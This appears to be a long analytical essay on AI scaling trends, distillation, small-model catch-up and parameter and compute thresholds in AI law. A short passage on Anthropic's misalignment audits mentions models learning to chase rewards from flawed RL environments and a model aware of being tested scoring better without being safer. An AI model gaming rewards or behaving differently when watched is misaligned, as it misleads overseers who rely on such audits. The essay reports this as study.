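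Davidson also explains how this can inflate a company's own estimate of its efficiency gains. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. If matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, the company reports a gain of about threefold. Part of that gain exists only because the 2026 methods were used at a larger scale. To exclude that part, the company would have to train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then measure how much compute it takes to match that model with the 2025 methods. In the example it takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5-fold.

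Davidson asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware, but the same bias applies to model size. If developers stopped scaling, some of the savings that the case for mid-sized models relies on would disappear. Davidson thinks the bias is small when a company compares models only a few months apart, so it weakens that case only modestly.

Patel and Han's results need a similar adjustment. They argue that model research has mainly helped by preventing the numerical breakdowns and memory shortages that would make larger runs impossible. Their experiment could not measure this because all its models were small. They also suspect that better text helps big models less. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful selection. A big model can also absorb mediocre text, and heavy filtering would force it to repeat the remaining text many times. Their 12-fold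 figure for text is therefore probably too high for frontier models.

Kaplan also gives a safety reason to prefer a large pretrained model over a small one with heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic gave four models the same post-training and used automated audits to score each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
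| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue high scores. Kaplan thinks that stronger pretrained models generalise better from the training meant to make them behave well. The evidence is thin because it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which could have lowered its score without making it safer.

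Developers will also have the hardware for larger runs. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while their training runs grew slowly, so the compute available for each run had increased. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Developers could therefore return to large runs at short notice, but they may choose not to. Anthropic has just postponed its next pretraining run for safety reasons, and its rivals may do the same.

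### What would tell the two sides apart in 2027

Both sides expect pretraining loss to keep falling in 2027, one because models will grow and the other because algorithms will improve. Another year of curves like those of November and December would therefore not show which side is right, unless the companies also published the compute used for each point.

Prices would not help much to tell the cases apart either. If Anthropic's January run uses the 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov now expects, at 60 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 2 trillion active parameters, a little over twice the lower estimate for Mythos 5. Nesov estimates that an operation costs 1.8 times less on Rubin chips than on the GB200, so Anthropic could serve the model on Rubin and charge nearly the same price as today. The top price would also stay flat in the mid-sized case.

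The table lists observations on which the two sides do disagree.

| Observation in 2027 | If pretraining moves to larger models | If frontier models stay mid-sized |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the best new models | Above 10²⁷ FLOP at one or more companies | Mostly below 10²⁶ FLOP, including the models that set records |
| Active parameters of the largest Claude model | About 1.4 to 2 trillion | About 0.5 trillion or less |
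| Recall of obscure facts | A clear step up in the largest models | Little change, with gains mainly in reasoning and coding |
| Open-weight flagships | More active parameters than Kimi K3's 104 billion | Similar or lower active counts, as with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| Loss at OpenAI | A further steep fall from new, larger runs | A slower fall once the catch-up effect has passed |

A statement like McCandlish's about the 2027 models would be the most direct test. Knowledge tests are outsiders' best substitute. At 8x sparsity, the two columns imply about 11 to 16 trillion and 4 trillion total parameters, a gap of roughly three to four times. Li's method has an error of about threefold either way, so it could barely distinguish them for a single model, though it would do better on a whole product line.

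The largest models are more likely to follow the first column than the second, because OpenAI and Anthropic have the chips for runs of 10²⁷ FLOP and Anthropic's next run is probably that large. But Kaplan can see the internal data, so his claim that a developer could stay at the frontier below 10²⁶ FLOP deserves more weight than outside extrapolations of the same curves. If the January run lasts about three months and is followed by months of reinforcement learning, its first product would not appear before mid-2027.

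## How capabilities reach small models

A much smaller model can match an older frontier model if developers train it on far more text per parameter, teach it with the outputs of a stronger model, or use better data and training methods than the older model had. Most small models benefit from all three, so measured rates of improvement rarely separate their effects.

### More text per parameter

Developers over-train small models mainly to make them cheap to run, but the extra text also makes them better. Tokens per active parameter in open-weight models grew about threefold a year from 2022 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The ratio was 20 for Chinchilla in 2022, and Epoch AI lists 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in 2024.

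The gains from extra text shrink toward zero because, in the loss law, more text reduces the data penalty, B/D^β, but not the size penalty, A/N^α, which depends only on the number of parameters. The table uses the re-estimated DeepMind constants to calculate how much text a smaller model needs to match Chinchilla's loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to Chinchilla |
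|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 9,800 | 20 |
| below about 11 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

Matching Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size takes 30% more training compute, and matching it with a model a quarter its size takes five times Chinchilla's compute. At about 11 billion parameters, the loss due to model size alone equals Chinchilla's entire loss above the irreducible minimum, so no amount of training data would let the smaller model match it. The real limit is probably a larger model size, since Sardana and colleagues found that the scaling law overestimates the gains from very long training.

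### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes answers and reasoning, and a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on that text. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1 as the teacher and, as students, Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the students with their teacher on contest mathematics (AIME), easier competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

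| Model | Total parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, a tiny fraction of what the students had already seen in pretraining.

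Epoch AI thinks, on patchy evidence, that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of tasks. It thinks a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same breadth of ability. Distillation also cannot entirely replace reinforcement learning, because a model that must handle many kinds of task still needs practice of its own.

Distillation requires an existing teacher model and access to it. A developer can keep its strongest model private or sell it only to chosen customers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Researchers disagree about how much such text helps the largest open-weight models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it contributed little to Kimi K3, and that Moonshot improved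 the model mainly by scaling up known methods.

### The densing law

The best-known measurement of how quickly small models improve comes from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

ρ = effective size / actual size

The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to reach the same test score. They estimated it in three steps:

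1. They trained six reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a loss law with a size term and a data term, measuring loss only on the answers to test questions.
2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score, using well-trained models of up to tens of billions of parameters.
3. For each model they wanted to rate, they worked back from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

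*Densing Law of LLMs* rates the density of 29 open-weight models using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. On the fitted trend, density doubles every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

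At that pace, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, which is a similar drop of about twelvefold a year. MMLU is one of the five benchmarks behind the densing law, so the two results are not independent.

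The weak point is the reference model. The largest one Xiao and colleagues trained had 828 million parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, so every effective size in the billions is an extrapolation, and so is the reference model's performance at 1 trillion tokens. Fixing the training text at 1 trillion tokens is also a problem because many of the rated models were trained on far more.

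Xiao and colleagues fitted their own constants, but DeepMind's give a sense of the distortion. A reference model limited to 1 trillion tokens would need about 23 billion parameters to match the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the smaller model gets a density of 2.9 from extra text alone. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would have a density of about 21. Llama 3.1 405B would have no effective size, because its loss above the floor (0.075) is lower than the data penalty for every reference model (0.085).

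Extra training text therefore counts as density under the law. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and cleaner training sets. They acknowledge that some developers include material similar to the tests in pretraining, which inflates scores.

Distillation usually did not raise density in their sample. Of the compressed models they checked, including small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model it came from. They suspect that developers had not trained the small versions for long enough.

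In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law paper "very suspect", but they don't give their reasons there. The direction of the trend is well supported, since small models do better on these tests every year, but the doubling time is much less certain.

### How fast the cost of catching up falls

Other estimates track training compute instead of parameters. The highest, based on 2023–2025 data, is that the compute needed falls about 60-fold each year. For each score on Artificial Analysis's index of model quality, a line is fitted through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model.

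The fitted rate depends heavily on the choice of score, ranging from twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. A weighted average is 57-fold and the median is 16-fold. The final forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

Epoch AI gives a much lower figure of about sixfold a year. It used frontier models to distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to more compute. A developer that is catching up has advantages over a frontier developer, because it can copy published methods, distil from stronger models and tune for existing benchmarks. A rate above sixfold is therefore plausible for catching up, but it is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can advance without more compute.

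Model size falls more slowly than compute at these rates. If tokens per parameter stay the same, 60-fold less compute gives a model about eight times smaller, and sixfold less gives one about 2.4 times smaller. The elevenfold fall in model size under the densing law fits the higher figures if developers triple the tokens per parameter each year. Training text would then shrink about 3.5-fold and compute about 37-fold.

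None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. A student trained with a sixtieth of the compute of last year's frontier model may match it partly because it learned from a teacher trained with as much compute as that model.

Prices have fallen more slowly than the highest estimate for compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. This rate also reflects cheaper hardware and competition between companies.

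### What runs on one consumer graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any size. The largest card it considered was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI assumed 4-bit storage at 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 gigabytes for a KV cache of 8,000 tokens, and 2 gigabytes for other software. Under these assumptions, the RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. The older RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, can hold about 27 billion.

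Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the consumer models and another to the frontier, then measured the average distance between them in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The shorter lags come from benchmarks with fixed questions, which developers can tune their models for. Epoch AI warns that developers are especially likely to have tuned small open models this way, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

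Long reasoning also takes up memory. A 20,000-token answer needs a cache of about 15 gigabytes, which by the same arithmetic reduces the largest model an RTX 5090 can hold to about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch AI has not published an update of this measurement, but its 2026 data allow a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 142.0, and o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3. A model small enough for an RTX 5090 therefore matched the frontier of 10 to 12 months earlier. This is only one model, and the hosted version may differ from the downloadable one.

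### What small models still lack

Small models have caught up much less in factual knowledge. A skill such as solving equations can take fewer parameters as training improves, but stored facts hardly compress. Li calculates that a founding year takes about 9 bits to record, even if the model can narrow it to about 500 plausible years.

Li tested 100 open-weight models to see whether newer ones recalled more facts, after allowing for size. If the densing law applied to facts, the share of correct answers at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

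Benjamin and Lawrence reran this test with several changes, such as comparing models only within the same family, and the result held each time. They did not confirm Li's size estimates for closed models. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the scoring was too generous to small models. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li has since changed the scoring, but the method's size estimates for closed models are less reliable than the finding about recall.

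A small model can make up for some missing knowledge by searching for it. Li cites earlier work in which models did poorly on questions about obscure subjects when answering from memory but did well when they could look up the answer. Searching helps less when a task depends on noticing that a fact is relevant.

Small models may also be weaker at long tasks, but published tests rarely compare them with large models on work that takes hours or days. Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. If a task has 100 independent steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes without an error 37% of the time, and one that gets 98% right does so 13% of the time.

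In one product line, the mini model trails the full model by a moderate margin on ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, and they scored 156.1 and 148.7 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, the flagship from seven months earlier, scored 150.0, slightly above the mini model. OpenAI has not published the size of any of these models.

### Open-weight models are mostly not small

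Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the strongest ones need a data centre to run. The table lists the five open-weight models that *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)* ranks highest for October 2026, followed by two small models it recommends for modest hardware. The memory figures cover only the parameters, at 4 bits each.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory | 32-gigabyte cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
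| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.02 trillion | 510 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 276 GB | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 377 GB | 12 |
| Step 5 Preview (StepFun) | 600 billion | 300 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1 |

Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory before any KV cache. Even its 104 billion active parameters would need 52 gigabytes, more than a single card holds, and the active set changes with every token. Moonshot already publishes the parameters in a 4-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, so compressing them further would probably reduce quality. A user could keep most of the experts in a computer's ordinary memory, but the model would then run very slowly.

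Open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones.

### How long new capabilities take to spread

Roughly four to eight months after a capability appears in a closed frontier model, large open-weight models make it available to companies, governments and criminals who can rent a server. It reaches anyone with a good gaming computer after about a year, usually in a narrower form.

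Dangerous skills have spread in a similar way. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In October, Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

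Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That was a fair reading of 2025, but the lag between frontier models and those that run on a consumer card comes from a period when leading models were fairly small. By Erdil's estimate, GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, five times what an RTX 5090 can hold. If Claude Mythos 5 has 7 to 10 trillion, it is about 200 times too large for the card and would need more than the hundredfold compression that Epoch AI already doubts.

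Larger frontier models will still raise what small ones can do, because they make better teachers and show other developers what is possible. Mathematics and coding should spread fastest, since a program can check a teacher's answers and the skills fit well into small models. Broad knowledge should spread more slowly. The lag between frontier models and those that run on a consumer graphics card will probably grow beyond a year if the largest models keep growing faster than the memory of these cards.

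## Why parameter counts work badly as legal thresholds

Some laws use the number of parameters to help decide which models need oversight, on the assumption that larger models are more capable and therefore more dangerous. That assumption has become less reliable since lawmakers adopted it, because a model small enough to run on a gaming computer can now match the frontier models of about a year earlier.

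### The laws and bills that use a count

The best-known example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that "contains at least tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Because every condition had to hold, a dangerous model with 8 billion parameters fell outside the definition. The order did not specify whether 13 billion counts as "tens of billions".

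President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His June 2026 order uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to determine which models it covers.

Recital 98 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, treats models with "at least a billion of parameters" and a large amount of training data as general-purpose models. The Act also requires developers to record the parameter count in their technical documentation. Annex XIII lists the count first among seven criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. The other criteria include training compute, benchmark results and the number of users, so the parameter count alone does not determine the designation.

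The European Commission, which enforces these rules, soon moved away from the billion-parameter test. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission preferred training compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

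The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill that three members of the US House introduced in March, still uses a parameter threshold. It covers models that generally have at least a billion parameters, but its duties apply only to companies whose models also meet one of four further tests, such as having more than 10 million monthly users.

### Developers choose the count

Developers can use the same compute to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute to train, yet Gopher had four times as many parameters and scored lower.

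To justify the 10²³ FLOP threshold in its guidelines, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each. One language model had 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another had only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The first model is therefore above a billion parameters but below the compute threshold, while the second is the reverse.

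The Commission matched 10²³ FLOP to a billion parameters only because companies train their small models on far more data than is compute-optimal. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²³ FLOP would train a model of about 29 billion parameters. The Commission also left out several models that academic and non-profit groups had trained with less compute, because it considered them unrepresentative.

Models with the same parameter count can also be very different. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, estimated that a trillion-parameter model would cost about $25 million to train under pre-Chinchilla practice and about $650 million under the Chinchilla rule. The more expensive model would be much more capable. Lohn concluded that training compute is a better way to compare models.

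### Which parameters to count

DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, so a law that does not specify which to count leaves the model's size ambiguous by a factor of 33. The word "contains" in the Biden order suggests the total. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, also suggests the total, since it has a field for the total number of parameters but none for the active number.

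Total parameter counts make very sparse models look more powerful than they are. Alibaba's M6, a weak model from 2021 with 10 trillion parameters, would exceed almost any threshold.

Estimates of training compute also depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. The Commission's guidelines give the formula 6 · P · D, where P is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, but only for some dense models. Applying it to V4-Pro's total count would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using the active count gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, just under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

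Basing the legal threshold on active parameters would not solve the problem. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash activates either 8 or 16 billion parameters, so it has no single active count. Both figures are far below V4-Pro's active count, although the two models are about equal in quality before the later stages of training.

### More capability in fewer parameters

A fixed threshold on model size becomes less useful as developers get more capability from each parameter. In two years, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU shrank from 540 billion parameters to 3.8 billion, so a threshold of "tens of billions" would cover the earlier model but not the later one.

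Distillation lets a developer make a small model more capable cheaply. Lohn describes how Stanford researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a few hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT's outputs and said it performed about as well as ChatGPT. That claim was too strong, as other researchers found that the model had mostly learned ChatGPT's style of writing. Later methods transferred more of the content, and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 has since come close to R1 on competition mathematics.

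A developer can also change the parameter count after training. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary, lists pruning among the ways to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour. Pruning deletes parameters that contribute little. The commentary also lists sparse upcycling, although this normally increases the total. It copies the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model to create several experts, so the total rises several-fold while the active count stays about the same.

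Parameters also differ in how much they can store. A 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit parameter only 16. Llama 3.1 405B occupies about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, roughly the same as V4-Pro at 4 bits, although V4-Pro has four times as many parameters (1.6 trillion).

The number of bits per parameter matters less in practice than it might seem. Models seem to store only two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so going from 16 bits to 4 probably does them little harm. It would matter more if developers began training models with one or two bits per parameter. Those models might need several times as many parameters to hold the same knowledge, and a size threshold would then treat them as far larger than models that know just as much.

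### Counts that outsiders cannot see

Most developers of the strongest models keep their parameter counts secret. Lohn estimated that GPT-4 has 369 to 520 billion parameters, based on its reported training cost of $100 million, and cited a rumour of 220 billion. The more common rumour is 1.8 trillion. Eight times 220 billion is about 1.8 trillion, so both rumours may refer to the same mixture-of-experts model, with one counting a single expert and the other counting all eight. Nobody outside OpenAI could determine from these figures whether GPT-4 is above or below a one-trillion-parameter threshold.

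Secrecy is a smaller problem for a regulator that can demand the parameter count. Under the EU code, the AI Office can request the total to at least two significant figures and must keep it confidential. National authorities and companies that build on the model see only a size range, and the top range, "more than 1 trillion", includes both Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and any model with 10 trillion. The public and independent researchers therefore have no way to check whether a developer has reported its models correctly.

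### Three models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a law covered every model with more than a trillion total parameters, and three developers each spent 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining. The square-root rule gives the first model √(10²⁶/120), or about 0.91 trillion, active parameters.

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters | Covered by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
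| Dense, compute-optimal | 20 | 18 trillion | 0.91 trillion | 0.91 trillion | No |
| Dense, over-trained | 200 | 58 trillion | 0.29 trillion | 0.29 trillion | No |
| 8x sparsity | 120 | 45 trillion | 0.37 trillion | 3.0 trillion | Yes |

The two models' total parameter counts differ tenfold, and the law covers only the sparse one. With the same compute, a model with 30x sparsity trained on 240 tokens per active parameter would have 7.9 trillion total parameters.

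The dense compute-optimal model is so close to the threshold that its legal status depends on which scaling law the developer used. With the re-estimated DeepMind constants, the best ratio for this budget is about 16 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The model would then have 1.02 trillion parameters, so the law would cover it.

These differences in size are a poor guide to quality. By the same constants, the over-trained model's loss above the floor is only about 10% higher than the compute-optimal model's, which matches a compute-optimal model trained with about 60% of the compute. The sparse model is probably the best of the three, since Nesov estimates that 8x sparsity is equivalent to about three times the compute. The law would therefore cover the strongest model in this example, but the model's size is an unreliable reason to cover it. The law would also cover V4-Pro, whose pretraining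 took only a tenth as much compute as any of the three.

A developer with more compute could avoid the law by training a modestly worse model. With 10²⁷ FLOP, the best dense model would have about 3 trillion parameters. If the developer kept the model just under 1 trillion parameters and used the remaining compute to train on more text, it would train on about 167 trillion tokens. Its loss above the floor would be about 9% higher than the best model's, but still 28% lower than that of the compute-optimal model in the table. The main obstacle is the supply of text, since 167 trillion tokens is most of the 200 trillion that Nesov assumes developers have.

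Making a model smaller to avoid the law could also make it riskier in one respect. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so more people could use it if the developer published its parameters or someone stole them.

### What a parameter count is good for

Anyone can verify the parameter count of an open-weight model by using the matrix dimensions listed in its files to calculate the total. Alibaba's publication of Qwen 3.8 resolved conflicting press reports about the model's size.

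Training compute is much harder to check from the finished model, because the parameters do not record how many tokens the model processed. A regulator needs the developer's records, and the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A parameter count is exact, and the developer normally fixes it before the main training run starts.

The parameter count also determines how much memory a model needs at a given precision, which limits the hardware that can run it. Qwen3.8-27B fits on one gaming card, while Kimi K3 would need dozens. Lohn found that small models were downloaded far more than large ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Among Meta's first LLaMA models, the 7-billion-parameter version had 25 times as many downloads as the 65-billion one. Lohn suggests this is partly because the smaller version runs on a single chip. The download figures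 date from 2023 and leave out the strongest models of the time, which were not available to download, but the hardware constraint still applies.

Existing thresholds cover the largest models, which the fewest people can run, so they work badly if the concern is how widely a model can spread. It would be better to test an open-weight model for dangerous abilities first and then use its memory needs to judge how many people could run it. A model that helps with cyberattacks and fits on a gaming graphics card deserves more urgent attention than an equally capable one that needs a server.

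Parameter counts are also useful in documentation. On the EU form, developers describe the hardware needed to run a model that others will install themselves, and a regulator can use the count to check the answer. The form would be more useful if it also included the number of active parameters and the number of bits per parameter. A regulator can already estimate the active count, N, from the compute listed for a benchmark task such as generating 100,000 tokens. Each token takes about 2N operations, so N is roughly the compute divided by twice the number of tokens. Multiplying N by six times the number of training tokens then gives a rough check on the reported pretraining compute.

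A law can sensibly use a low minimum size, like the billion parameters in the House bill, to exclude tiny models. But the minimum needs an exception, because the Commission's 600-million-parameter example took more training compute than its 3.8-billion-parameter example. The bill's word "generally" allows such an exception.

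## Training-compute thresholds and the proposed alternatives

Lawmakers who moved away from parameter counts mostly chose training compute, which rises with the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The EU and three US states now use a compute threshold to help decide which developers have safety duties.

### The lines in force

The EU's AI Act uses two training-compute thresholds. The developer of a general-purpose model, normally one trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, must document it and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 51, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this higher threshold, but can argue that the model is an exception to the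 presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as the reporting rules in President Biden's revoked 2023 order. Their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the dates and reporting deadlines for New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's audit rule.

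| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Status | Notable duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, from the guidelines | None | In force | Documentation, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days |
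| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | From January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The compute counted toward the legal thresholds includes more than the C in the compute-optimal rule, which covers only pretraining. The EU total also includes fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic text. California's includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

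### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard argument for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because capability tends to rise with compute and compute is practical to use. They do not claim that it measures danger.

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for precautions. Outsiders can check the figure using records of the chips, the electricity and the length of the run. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate from chips and running time is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ given by 6 · N · D.

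Compute is also hard to reduce without losing capability, at least for a developer using the same methods as its rivals. Because compute rises with cost, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler concluded that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

### Sara Hooker's objections

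Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Small models often beat older models many times their size. Instruction tuning, tool use and step-by-step reasoning add a lot of capability for little compute. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can justify a particular threshold in advance.

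The same amount of compute can also carry different risks in different fields. A model trained on biological sequences could be dangerous at a scale that would be harmless for a chatbot, and Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for such models. Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the distribution of recent models, combined with an index of several risk measures.

Events have mostly supported her first point. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took far more pretraining compute than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index. Caputo had already warned that laws then being prepared in the US, the EU, the UK and China were largely based on the assumption that more pretraining was the way to more capable models.

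But Heim and Koessler also reject compute as the only test, so the disagreement is about how often a dangerous model falls below the threshold. If that is rare, a crude threshold backed by testing is adequate. How often it happens depends on how developers choose to spend their compute.

### How allocation choices move a model across a line

DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining compute was only 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, well within the 30% error that the Commission accepts in estimates.

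Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning compute, so a developer cannot avoid their thresholds just by relabelling its compute. At about 8 · N operations per reinforcement learning token, V4-Pro would cross 10²⁵ FLOP after roughly 760 billion such tokens, a small number compared with its 33 trillion pretraining tokens. But reinforcement learning has recently added more capability per operation than pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, the new post-training methods cut the total training cost about ninefold. At a constant price per operation, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the state thresholds and barely above the EU's.

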